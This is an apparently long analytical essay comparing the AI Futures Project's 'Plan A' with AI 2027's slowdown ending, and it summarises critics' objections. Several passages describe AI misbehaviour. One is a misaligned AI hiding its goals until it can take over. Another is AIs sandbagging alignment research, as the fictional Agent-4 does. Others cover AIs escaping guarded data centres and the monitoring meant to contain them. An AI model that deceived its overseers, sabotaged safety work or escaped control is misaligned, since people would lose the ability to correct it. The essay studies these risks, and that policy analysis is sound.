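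This would be a large project by today's standards. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit) at the start of 2029, so 1.5 per cent would be 3 million. Alexander applies the percentage to China's own chips, which would make the project smaller, but the world figure is a harder test of the plan.

It is also close to the worst case the authors consider likely. They estimate with 80 per cent confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. Their middle estimate is about 1.5 million chips. In the version of the story that follows a secret project, the project has about 500,000.

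A simple calculation shows why even 3 million chips would probably take years to produce superintelligence. It is much cruder than the authors' own model. Suppose that without a deal, the leading developer would use a tenth of the world's chips for research, or 20 million, and would need one more year. If the speed of research is proportional to the number of chips, then:

cheater's time = 1 year × (20 million ÷ number of hidden chips)

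Research probably doesn't slow down that much, because a project with fewer chips can choose its experiments more carefully. The last column of the table is instead based on the assumption that speed is proportional to the square root of the number of chips, so a project with a quarter of the chips works half as fast.

| Hidden chips | Share of the world's chips | Time if speed is proportional | Time under the square-root rule |
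|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 13 years | 3.7 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 40 years | 6.3 years |

Every figure comes out in years. Alexander reports that the authors' calculation gives a cheater "somewhere north of a decade", even with the full 1.5 per cent. That is longer than the top row, and the crude calculation leaves out some of the cheater's problems. A company in an open race would keep buying chips during the year, while the cheater can't easily get more because inspectors are watching the factories. Chips also wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use.

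But the cheater would have a big advantage because everybody else would be publishing their research. A better training method, once published, would work just as well on hidden chips as on inspected ones. Under Plan A, the consortium would therefore steer companies towards improving AI with more chips instead of better algorithms, because algorithms spread more easily than chips. If the world's supply of chips doubled every year, a hidden stock that began at 1.5 per cent of the total and didn't grow would be about 0.02 per cent after six years.

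The cheater would also have to stay hidden the whole time. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no secret project exists, because they have better lie detectors and better ways to inspect AI systems without exposing private data. Neither government can rely on having these tools in 2029, so the first years of the deal depend much more on counting chips correctly.

### Open research and a rising ceiling

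In the early 2030s, with most of the chips under inspection, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek start training stronger AIs again. The two countries' governments limit how capable these AIs can be, and both raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Anyone in the world can use the resulting AIs.

The companies also have to publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research clusters, but conversations with customers stay private. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* (2026), the authors also want the public to have access to the advanced models that companies now use only internally. Kokotajlo expects the companies to dislike this.

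This openness goes well beyond the transparency measures Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. It lets safety researchers everywhere work on the real systems, and it makes it harder for an executive or a president to train the AIs to be secretly loyal. It also lets companies that are behind catch up, so dozens around the world eventually reach the frontier.

The authors hope that openness will also slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can read. But the first company to use a discovery might still profit from it. According to a reply under the AI Futures Project's launch post, Romeo Dean accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Regulators would then have to judge which ideas are too powerful to allow, and ideas are much harder to inspect than data centers.

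Other countries join the consortium with little say over its rules. In return for following them, they get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks the plan could work without these countries, because they couldn't do much with AI on their own. But spreading data centres around the world makes it harder for one or two governments to control them all.

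Because of all this building, if the deal collapsed after several years, everyone would start racing again with perhaps 10 or 100 times as many chips as before. The intelligence explosion would then be even faster than the one they had avoided. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built since the deal began to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both sides to roughly where they started.

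The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine in which each side can destroy the other. It works only if each country can reach the other's new data centres. One reader of the launch post described the proposal as putting all the data centres in Mongolia, under threat of Chinese bombing, and doubted that investors would be enthusiastic.

### Stopping at the level of top human experts

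In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the ceiling. By then, AIs are about as good as the best human experts at everything, and cheaper and faster, but not yet superintelligent.

The authors chose this level because they think people could still use such AIs safely without fully trusting them. The AIs would work inside heavily guarded data centres, where people and other AIs would monitor them and keep them from escaping. The authors don't think these safeguards would contain a superintelligence, so the AIs have to help solve alignment before anyone builds one.

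Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox several reasons why this could take years. The main one is that a misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Developers normally test a product, see it fail, and fix it, but they can't safely do that with an AI that fails only once it is powerful enough to take over.

Delays would also accumulate. On the way to superintelligence, researchers might change their basic methods several times, and each time they might have to stop, look for problems and start training again. Making the system safe may also take time. Kokotajlo compares this to making a car, which can't be safe if the manufacturer spends nothing on seat belts. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

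He doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research. He thinks a billion AIs that think 100 times as fast as people could plausibly do the work in a few years. They would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of human research every year, although experiments would still take time and people would have to understand the results.

The first AIs to do this work may not be trustworthy, and might do alignment research badly on purpose, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. So researchers first get what useful work they can from closely watched AIs, and use it to produce AIs that will do honest research. In the best case, they eventually replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour they can prove.

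People also have to decide what an aligned AI should want. It could obey its government, follow the general will of humanity, or try to work out for itself what is right. Alexander expects each country to choose its AIs' values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the AIs to bargain over any conflicts.

If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent if the world adopts Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which has similar odds of one in six. The authors estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the world will adopt the plan, so the chance that it does so and avoids catastrophe is only about 4 to 17 per cent. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people won't solve these problems in time.

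### Why the delay is about a decade

Alexander gives several reasons to aim for a decade instead of fifty years, even if more time makes AI safer. The most important is that the deal probably wouldn't last fifty years. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

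If the deal had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 57 per cent chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, since 0.95¹¹ is about 0.57. Its chance of surviving 50 years would be 8 per cent.

The same reasoning explains why the authors don't simply freeze AI in 2029 and leave alignment to human researchers. What matters is whether someone solves alignment before the deal collapses:

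chance of solving it in time ≈ yearly chance of solving it ÷ (yearly chance of solving it + yearly chance of collapse)

If human researchers had a 2 per cent chance of success each year, they would finish before the deal collapsed 2 times in 7, or about 29 per cent of the time. If AI researchers raised the yearly chance to 15 per cent, the overall chance would be 15 in 20, or 75 per cent. These figures are also invented, but they show why building stronger AIs during a slowdown could be worthwhile. The argument fails if the stronger AIs make the deal much more likely to collapse, or if people can't keep control of them.

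Hidden projects also limit how long everyone else can take. If a cheater would need a little over ten years to build something decisive, everyone else should have finished by then, unless inspectors have become good enough to rule out cheating.

Training an AI also takes fewer chips each year as chips and algorithms improve. An AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city might one day need only the computers in a university department. Anyone could then hide enough chips to build a dangerous AI, so counting chips would no longer work. Governments could slow this trend cheaply, but Alexander thinks that stopping it might require authoritarian measures or much slower economic growth.

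He also considers a danger of waiting that the main scenario leaves out. Until superintelligence arrives, people still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that it might prevent. The risk from AI falls as alignment research continues, but these other risks add up, so at some point waiting longer would do more harm than good. On this consideration alone, he would wait slightly longer than the other reasons suggest, but still decades, not centuries.

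The reasons support a delay of one to three decades but don't establish 2040 exactly. The authors chose a date near the short end of that range, which leaves only about five years with AI at the level of top human experts, although Alexander writes at one point of spending about ten.

### Sharing the wealth and the power

Plan A slows AI research, but life in the scenario changes faster than it ever has. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and governments then have to limit growth to one doubling a year by capping total computing power and letting companies trade the right to use it.

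The limit exists because unequal growth could start another arms race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. The ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by 25 per cent each year and be about nine times higher after ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). The governments also confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones, where they can all watch for dangerous projects such as bioweapons.

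In Plan A, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend" from the income that AIs and robots produce. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold. The dividend can rise faster because the authors tie it to the production of computing power. But the number is so large that it is better evidence of how they think about AI than of what anyone would receive.

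Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable materially but finds the social side hard to predict. Old political factions might disappear, and AIs might come up with new ideologies that people fight over. He thinks society would change more slowly than the AIs' speed suggests, because humans would think at the same pace as they do now, but the change would still feel very fast to them.

The plan's approach to political power depends on its earlier steps. Because many companies in many countries have reached the same ceiling, people can choose between similar AIs and see what went into each one. Kokotajlo compares this to food with an ingredient label. He thinks this choice and transparency would keep a few giant companies from using armies of AIs to manipulate elections.

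The authors also hope that AI advisers will improve politics. Voters and officials would use AIs with good forecasting records to predict what each policy would do, which is how the authors explain a government that keeps making good decisions into the 2030s. Alexander calls the middle of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". That description fits this part best, because people who distrust experts now may not trust an AI with a good record either.

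### The limited handover in 2040

Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes the power to launch nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday decisions. But if one of them attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AIs would refuse.

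The reasons for not delaying too long also support the handover. During a long delay, people might break the deal, run a secret project or start a nuclear war. Giving aligned AIs a veto over the most dangerous actions would make these much less likely and reduce the need to hurry. The handover is probably the hardest step in Plan A to reverse, because an AI that could stop a coup could presumably stop people from taking its veto away. The alignment research must therefore have succeeded before the handover, since a mistake could be permanent.

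The handover doesn't require superintelligence. The AIs that receive these powers are still about as capable as top human experts, and people would need stronger evidence before trusting anything smarter. In the story, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long.

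## How Plan A differs from the slowdown ending

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project promised recommendations "quite different from what is depicted here", and Plan A mostly fits that description. It gives people years instead of months, opens AI research to the public, and spreads control of AI across many companies and countries. Its technical approach to alignment differs much less, and in both stories people eventually hand a great deal of power to AIs.

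| | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to superintelligence | Four months, from December 2027 to April 2028 | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 |
| What sets it off | A leaked memo, public anger and a 6–4 vote | Alarming advances and a president who campaigned on the plan |
| AI research | Secret, apart from some outside experts | Companies publish it |
| Chips | One American company has half the world's supply | Both countries inspect nearly all of them |
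| US–China agreement | Two AIs arrange it after an arms build-up | Governments negotiate it before superintelligence exists |
| Checks on alignment | A few months of work, then one chance with Safer-4 | Years of work with AIs at the level of top human experts |
| Who controls the AIs | Ten to twenty executives and officials | Dozens of companies, within limits set mainly by two governments |

The slowdown in Plan A also starts roughly 18 months earlier relative to AI capabilities. The committee votes about six months after OpenBrain has automated coding, while the deal in Plan A comes about a year before AIs could have automated it. The governments in Plan A can therefore negotiate before any AI resembles Agent-4, which by the time of the vote runs much of OpenBrain and is working against it.

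These differences don't prove that the authors reject everything in the middle column. OpenBrain's leaders start from a worse position, so a choice could be their best option and still be left out of a plan that begins earlier. The evidence is stronger when an author has criticised a choice for reasons that would also apply in October 2027.

### Which steps the authors reject

| Step in the slowdown ending | Do the authors reject it? | Basis |
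|---|---|---|
| Going back to models with readable reasoning | No | Plan A keeps it |
| Relying on a few months to solve alignment | Yes | Stated |
| Giving a small committee control | Yes | Stated |
| Keeping the research secret | Yes | Stated as a general policy |
| Merging the American AI companies | Yes | Very nearly stated |
| Sabotaging DeepCent | Probably | Inferred |
| Choosing "We win, they lose" over a deal | Almost certainly | Inferred |
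| Hiding the AIs' bargain from China's government | Probably | Inferred |
| Accepting the AIs' treaty in July 2028 | Unclear | The alternatives may have been worse |

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the host asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't fix alignment in a month or two. Kokotajlo called it a deep unsolved problem and said, "Most things take more than three months." In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes about three months to get from the vote to Safer-2.

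On the merger, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even several leading AI companies would be "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they were all in one country, because the government could nationalise them and leave one man in control of all the AIs. In the slowdown ending, the President does something close to this in November 2027, although he has to share control with the rest of the committee.

Kokotajlo's argument for publishing research also counts against the Oversight Committee. He said that a regulator is only a few people, who may lack expertise or come under a company's influence, so outsiders should be able to judge the research. He also asked how the Supreme Court could tell whether a president was using AIs unconstitutionally if it didn't know how they were trained or what they were doing. Committee members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AIs, but the story gives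 no such access to the courts or Congress.

Kokotajlo's criticism of using each AI to align the next applies less clearly to the slowdown ending. He described a company putting its AI in charge of building a successor, which builds another, faster and faster, and said that "the base case isn't working" because today's AIs aren't aligned. OpenBrain partly addresses this by building Safer-3 only after people have read Safer-2's reasoning and concluded that it has the right goals. But it then goes from Safer-2 to superintelligence in about three months, and Kokotajlo would presumably still object to that.

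Kokotajlo describes Plan B as a range of hostile measures against China, from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes. In the slowdown ending, the United States uses strict export controls and cyber sabotage. The authors prefer Plan A to Plan B, so they would presumably not choose sabotage while a deal was possible, but they might accept it if talks failed. They seem much less likely to support the President's decision in February 2028, when he rejects a compromise that Safer-3 has just told him could give each side most of what it wants and provide more time.

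Both scenarios have special economic zones, where robots build factories and more robots. In the slowdown ending, the two countries create the zones to avoid red tape and try to outbuild each other. In Plan A, governments keep the fastest growth inside the zones so that everyone can inspect it. The authors seem to object to an uncontrolled build-up rather than to the zones.

Hiding the AIs' bargain from China's government also conflicts with Plan A, which depends on each side being able to check on the other. But telling Beijing the truth in July 2028 might have alerted DeepCent-2, so the authors could dislike the secrecy and still think it was the safest choice by then.

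Plan A is fairly good evidence that the authors approve of OpenBrain's return to readable reasoning. *Introducing Plan A* explains that companies would have no reason to rush towards unreadable reasoning once they stopped racing, and that people would monitor the AIs' written thoughts carefully. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that neuralese was an example of research that outsiders might notice and try to stop.

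### How the authors describe the ending now

People close to the project now describe the slowdown ending more harshly than AI 2027 did. Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027, sums up its likely outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A*, where he speaks only for himself. He writes that a world on this path is heading for "permanent techno-oligarchy" if it survives. According to the introduction to Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, AI 2027 ended in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power".

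In 2025 the authors called the slowdown ending their best guess at how humanity could successfully muddle through. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that people who expect to muddle through should explain how, and offered AI 2027 as an example of what that might look like. "It doesn't end very well," he said. He may have been thinking mainly of the race ending, but he didn't exempt the slowdown ending.

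Lifland gave a milder summary for AXRP that month, saying that OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI and that its alignment work turns out to have succeeded. He did not mention who ends up in charge.

The harsher descriptions leave out the chance that the committee gives up its power, perhaps because the authors think it too unlikely to mention. They were also promoting an alternative, and in a short summary, "oligarchy" makes a stronger case for it than "possibly oligarchy". Either way, these descriptions fit the original disclaimers, since people who had meant the ending as advice would be unlikely to summarize it this way a year later.

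### What the two scenarios have in common

Someone builds superintelligence in both Plan A and the slowdown ending, so people who don't want anyone to build it have reason to reject both. According to Axios, Plan A holds that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready.

Much of the technical work is the same too. In both, people get useful research from AIs they don't fully trust and use it to make AIs they can trust more. Plan A mainly adds time and better security. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system, and guards search people for USB drives. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades, whereas in AI 2027 Chinese spies copy Agent-2 in under two hours.

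Both stories also include bargaining with misaligned AIs. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 gives DeepCent-2 a share of space in return for peace. Alexander writes that under Plan A, people should be ready to trade with an AI that escapes or makes progress towards escaping, instead of treating it purely as an enemy. People would be in a much stronger position than in the slowdown ending's July 2028, when they depend on a superintelligence to negotiate for them.

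The most important similarity between Plan A and the slowdown ending is that both transfer authority to AIs. Either transfer would be very hard to undo. In the slowdown ending, the transfer begins about three months after the first superintelligence arrives, when both countries start installing chips that can run only Consensus-1. In Plan A, it comes only after years of research, and before the AIs become superintelligent.

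Plan A has much better evidence behind its transfer than the slowdown ending does, but it can't completely avoid having only one chance at alignment. Alexander says that proving an approach works for superintelligence is harder than proving it works for AIs at the level of top human experts. Studying the weaker AIs for longer makes a mistake less likely, but it doesn't give people a way to recover from one. They will eventually have to build the first stronger AI, and a misaligned AI might hide its goals until then.

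In the slowdown ending, AIs divide space between themselves, while Plan A's epilogue and a supplement discuss auctioning galaxies. Alexander says the team kept the auction idea out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington.

### Why the authors could write a safer story in 2026

The authors had most of the technical ideas for Plan A when they published AI 2027. In a box about the talks of December 2027, AI 2027 describes tamper-resistant monitoring devices for chips and argues that small secret data centres couldn't keep up with large monitored ones. It concludes that the main problem is "not technical but political", which agrees with what Lifland later said about the authors' failed attempt to write a longer slowdown.

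In another box, AI 2027 suggests limiting concentration of power by setting transparent rules for the advice AIs give, sharing some capabilities widely, and having many people monitor the most powerful ones. Plan A applies similar ideas to the whole world.

Plan A differs from the slowdown ending mainly in what the authors had to make believable. For the slowdown ending, they asked what the President and the committee would most likely do on the way to a good outcome. Plan A makes America wise "by narrative fiat", as Alexander puts it, so the authors needed a plausible account of why Beijing would choose a deal and keep to it, but not of why Washington would.

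This assumption would have helped in 2025, but probably not enough. Plan A's monitoring devices would take one or two years to prepare, and in October 2027 OpenBrain is about two months from superintelligence if it keeps racing. Wise governments could have switched off their chips instead. AI 2027 describes this as the most reliable agreement, because inspectors can easily see whether chips are off, but says it would be extremely costly.

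Hidden chips would still have been a serious problem. AI 2027 estimates that a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the previous computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. At that rate, two months of work would take 40 months. But Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that having a tenth of the chips might make research only about three times slower. Applying the same pattern to 5 per cent of the chips gives:

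speed = 0.05^0.48 ≈ 0.24

The secret project would then run at about a quarter of full speed and need only eight or nine months. This rough calculation uses a number that Kokotajlo called a guess, but it shows why good decisions alone might not have saved the characters. Plan A also needs the early start and inspectors who can find nearly all the chips.

### Whether Plan A still depends on luck

Plan A depends less on luck than the slowdown ending does. Under Plan A, researchers don't need to expose a dishonest AI within weeks or find a working alignment method in a month, and they can extend the pause if they fail. Plan A also spreads AI among many companies, so the outcome depends less on whether the members of one committee are decent people.

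Plan A still depends on luck, but much of that luck is now in whether the American government acts wisely rather than in whether Safer-2 turns out to be aligned. The difference matters because a government can decide to follow a recommendation, while nobody can decide that an experiment will succeed. Political will is therefore not a matter of luck for a president who reads Plan A, though it still is for everyone who has to hope that the president agrees.

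The government also has to keep making good choices from 2029 to 2040, a period that includes presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If the plan had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each election (an invented figure), it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both. Alexander calls the plan's AI advisers the team's "excuse" for the political will in the middle of the story.

The slowdown ending gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It was an attempt to predict what an American government would do, and in it the government returns to racing within four months of the vote to slow down. The President also uses emergency powers to merge the AI companies, which doesn't happen in Plan A. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed the omission and argued that a government frightened of AI companies would have strong political reasons to take them over and could use the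 Defense Production Act, the same law the President uses in AI 2027.

The authors estimate that governments probably won't adopt Plan A, but that the world would probably avoid catastrophe if they did. The launch post still calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", whereas AI 2027 said that nobody should aim for the slowdown ending.

A plan that is unlikely to be adopted can still be worth aiming for if carrying out part of it helps. Publishing safety research or tracking chips would probably be useful even if China never signed a deal. Carrying out only part of the slowdown ending would be much more dangerous, because if the merger happened and alignment then failed, people would not have the second-best AIs that Buterin wanted as a defence.

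But starting Plan A and then abandoning it could be worse than never starting, because many more chips would have been built in the meantime. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as many chips would make AI research ten times faster, so a final race that would have taken a year might take little more than a month. To make the new data centres easy to destroy, he wants each to have a kill switch that both the United States and China can use. If the two governments stopped trusting each other, the plan would depend on those switches working and on someone being willing to use them.

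## Objections to Plan A and events since its publication

Plan A asks governments to make large sacrifices because of superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and which many of the plan's critics don't expect soon. Zvi Mowshowitz gathered early reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, where he recommends reading the plan but doesn't endorse it. He thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, but he says that people who disagree should oppose Plan A because, if they are right, the sacrifices would be made to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

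Vitalik Buterin, who had criticised the slowdown ending for relying on one AI, was more favourable to Plan A. He would side with its detractors if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive around 2030, but he is sure of neither. He liked that the plan would let a few governments shut down everyone's computing power, including their own, but would not let them shut down only their enemies'.

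For someone as unsure as Buterin, the plan is worth adopting if:

chance of superintelligence × net benefit if it comes > chance it doesn't come × cost if it doesn't

If the benefits were ten times the downsides (an invented ratio), a chance above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, would be enough. If they were only twice the downsides, the chance would have to be above 33 per cent. The estimate of the benefits has to allow for the plan failing, so critics who doubt it would work should demand a higher chance. Mowshowitz doesn't think the downsides are obviously small enough to make the decision easy.

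Buterin suggested that the two camps agree now on some warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and promise to consider a slowdown if enough of them appear. Sceptics could accept this because they expect that the signs will never appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have already crossed several supposed red lines without slowing down. Unemployment of 25 per cent might also come too late, because Plan A's deal begins about a year before AIs could have automated coding.

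In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a team member said that almost every disagreement about the plan follows from whether superintelligence is real. A reader replied that his belief in superintelligence was central to some of his doubts.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Kokotajlo accepts that governments may ignore the plan. He told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed, and asked him whether a more optimistic message would be more persuasive. He said the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn the analysis into something compelling.

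Mowshowitz answers the objection about political will with the example of Covid. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted lockdowns lasting months or trillions of dollars in cash payments. The example shows that governments can quickly do things that had seemed impossible. But they took most of those measures at home, after people had started dying, while Plan A needs rival governments to let each other's inspectors in before a disaster happens.

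One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post expected the government to take over the AI companies and thought an election could lead to this. If voters are frightened, the reader argued, candidates will compete to offer the simplest and most drastic answer, and a takeover is easier to explain than a treaty with China. The reader also doubted that a government worried enough to make the deal would leave such dangerous technology in private hands.

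The authors don't seem to have replied to this prediction. They did reply to Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and had accused them of proposing nationalisation in all but name. They said the companies stay private in Plan A, and that publishing the research would make it harder for a president to bully the companies. This reply explains what the authors want, but a frightened government could still start with Plan A's inspections and then seize the companies.

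China might refuse for a different reason. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will grow or shrink. China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. As a rising power, it may not believe that it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid being left behind, even if it does need one.

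One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would significantly weaken their account of China's motives. He added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. That is true, but it means that one country's reasons for signing tend to weaken as the other's grow stronger. The deal is most likely when both sides are afraid of losing, or when both fear AI more than they fear each other.

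Yishan, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks China would accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. If the United States insists on staying ahead, no terms exist that both would sign. Mowshowitz agrees that finding such terms would be difficult, but expects both countries to gain so much from a deal that they would have a strong reason to keep looking. Krier asked what would happen to Taiwan. In their reply, the authors repeated that the present race is terrible for China but did not mention Taiwan.

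China has shown some sign of interest in joint rules. Semafor noted that China's top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up its plans for a global AI cooperation organisation. However, joining such an organisation would be a much smaller step than opening data centres to American auditors.

### Whether the deal would hold

Plan A describes in detail how each country could see the other's AI research and destroy its new data centres. The LessWrong critic objects that the plan includes very little about how the countries would settle a dispute before one of them resorted to destroying data centres. In the scenario, they ban a training method when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe. The critic points out that international agreements normally replace raw bargaining with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes, and asks whether the plan is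 to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

The critic also thinks the threat of destroying data centres would work less well than nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but no similar instrument can detect an intelligence explosion, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another. A country might then destroy the data centres by mistake, or for some unrelated advantage.

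Suppose, for example, the American and Chinese economies are the same size, and losing the data centres would shrink America's by 60 per cent and China's by 40 per cent (both figures are invented). Both countries would be much poorer, but China's economy would be one and a half times the size of America's. American leaders who foresaw this might never sign the agreement.

One Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better system. He still thought that open research plus the mutual threat would be a big improvement on today. He may be right, but the critic was partly objecting that governments wouldn't sign without knowing the rules. The critic suspects that the rules will be hard to agree on, because any voting system that satisfied the US would probably be unacceptable to China.

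Other readers worried that someone might find a way to build superintelligence with few chips, perhaps by imitating the brain more closely, and that inspectors couldn't catch the discovery. Counting chips would then no longer protect anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post replied that such leaps are historically rare, and that they would be more worrying if someone could explain why Plan A would lead to much more effort to find them.

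A cheap breakthrough may be more likely under Plan A because anyone can study the best research, and by the mid-2030s there are huge numbers of AIs as good as top human experts. The plan is meant to limit this risk by making the AIs released to the public bad at AI research. A long delay also gives a rare event more time to happen. If the chance of a cheap breakthrough were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), it would be about 10 per cent over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040.

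### Calls for a complete halt

Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would prefer a shutdown to Plan A. He called the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He expects people who use AIs for alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He also thinks people would be unlikely to listen to that answer.

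Soares still thinks an attempt at Plan A might save people by accident. If it produced clear evidence that alignment was failing, world leaders might switch to Plan S, the shutdown. But they would have to do so after years in which AI had made their countries rich.

In the LessWrong thread *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, another supporter of a shutdown argued that Plan A can fail in more ways because it is more complex, and that political momentum was already moving towards Plan S. The reply repeated the authors' usual argument that no ban on AI progress can last forever, and that when it ended the world would face the same choice again, possibly with a stronger China. Neither side has good evidence about how long such a ban would last. If it lasted 30 years and people used the time well, its eventual collapse might matter much less.

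A commenter on the LessWrong critique gave another reason to prefer a halt. Under any plan that builds powerful AI and shares control of it, the commenter argued, the people in charge will always be tempted to follow the same plan but keep control for themselves. A Plan A co-author agreed that the technology concentrates power by default. He said that several governments sharing control would be far less bad than one dictator, and that Plan A was about the best plan available, "except maybe Plan S".

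### Privacy, government power and cost

Critics of government power fear Plan A's inspections more than the AIs. The writer Ramez Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls it a recipe for it. He thinks it violates at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against searches. Mowshowitz replies that free countries accepted stronger restrictions during Covid and both world wars without becoming dictatorships, and that Naam doesn't offer an alternative that would work if superintelligence were coming.

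The LessWrong critique quantifies the privacy objection. As its author reads the plan, 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power could run AIs under a guarantee that nobody records what users ask. Another 100 million H100s' worth could run under a partial guarantee, and 100 billion under none. If companies used each allowance in full, only about a millionth of the computing power would carry the full guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced models that people can download and run themselves, so users could not turn to those instead.

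One author said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on downloadable models and with much more private computing. When a reader warned that terrorists would then use those models to engineer pandemics, a member of the team said this would probably happen eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. The authors could therefore give up some of the surveillance, but they would be accepting another serious risk.

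The authors say that Krier underestimates how much the American government can already do. It can look inside data centres, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, or block a model's release with export controls. Plan A would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. A commenter objected that a president who exercises these powers today uses up political capital and might lose in court. Another pointed out that investigators today have to ask a company for users' conversations and give a reason, whereas monitoring equipment in the data centre could give them direct access.

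These objections seem right, because a power that officials can use quietly is different from one they have to fight for. One of the authors eventually accepted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly. He rejected the charge of central planning, because the plan caps computing power but lets companies trade the right to use it.

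Maxwell Tabarrok objected to the delay, asking what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic, safe if developers had paused in 2023. He argued that companies improve safety as they improve their products, because customers want AIs they can control. Larsen replied that the plan is to scale quickly to the level of top human experts "and only then pause". His reply leaves out the plan's earlier halt in training new frontier models while inspectors install the monitoring devices. But it answers the point about 2023, since the authors also think that pausing at low capability teaches researchers little.

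Krier doubts that the American economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032, and Mowshowitz also finds the economic forecasts too optimistic. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would still work if growth were slower. It would probably still work as a safety measure, but growth also funds the citizen's dividend, which is one reason the authors expect the public to support the deal for a decade.

### How much depends on open research

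Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, strongly supports making AI research public. METR had just questioned the leading companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. It had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and press officers vetted the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. If research were public, outsiders could follow up on anything that looked odd without having to guess beforehand what would matter.

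But the same author calls the proposal "a very tall order", since it would require powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a weaker system in which outside auditors inspect the companies, but thinks it could still achieve a lot.

The authors disagree somewhat about how much transparency the plan needs. Ryan Greenblatt described verification and very strong transparency as the core of the plan, while another member of the team told a commenter that total transparency isn't essential and weaker versions would fit. When critics say that the plan gives governments too much power, the authors reply that everyone will be able to see what governments and companies are doing, so the weaker versions would do less to answer Krier and Naam.

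One author acknowledged that even under total transparency, outsiders would see nearly all the training code but only some of the training data, and would have to rely on AIs to check the rest.

### Whether an explicit recommendation ended the confusion

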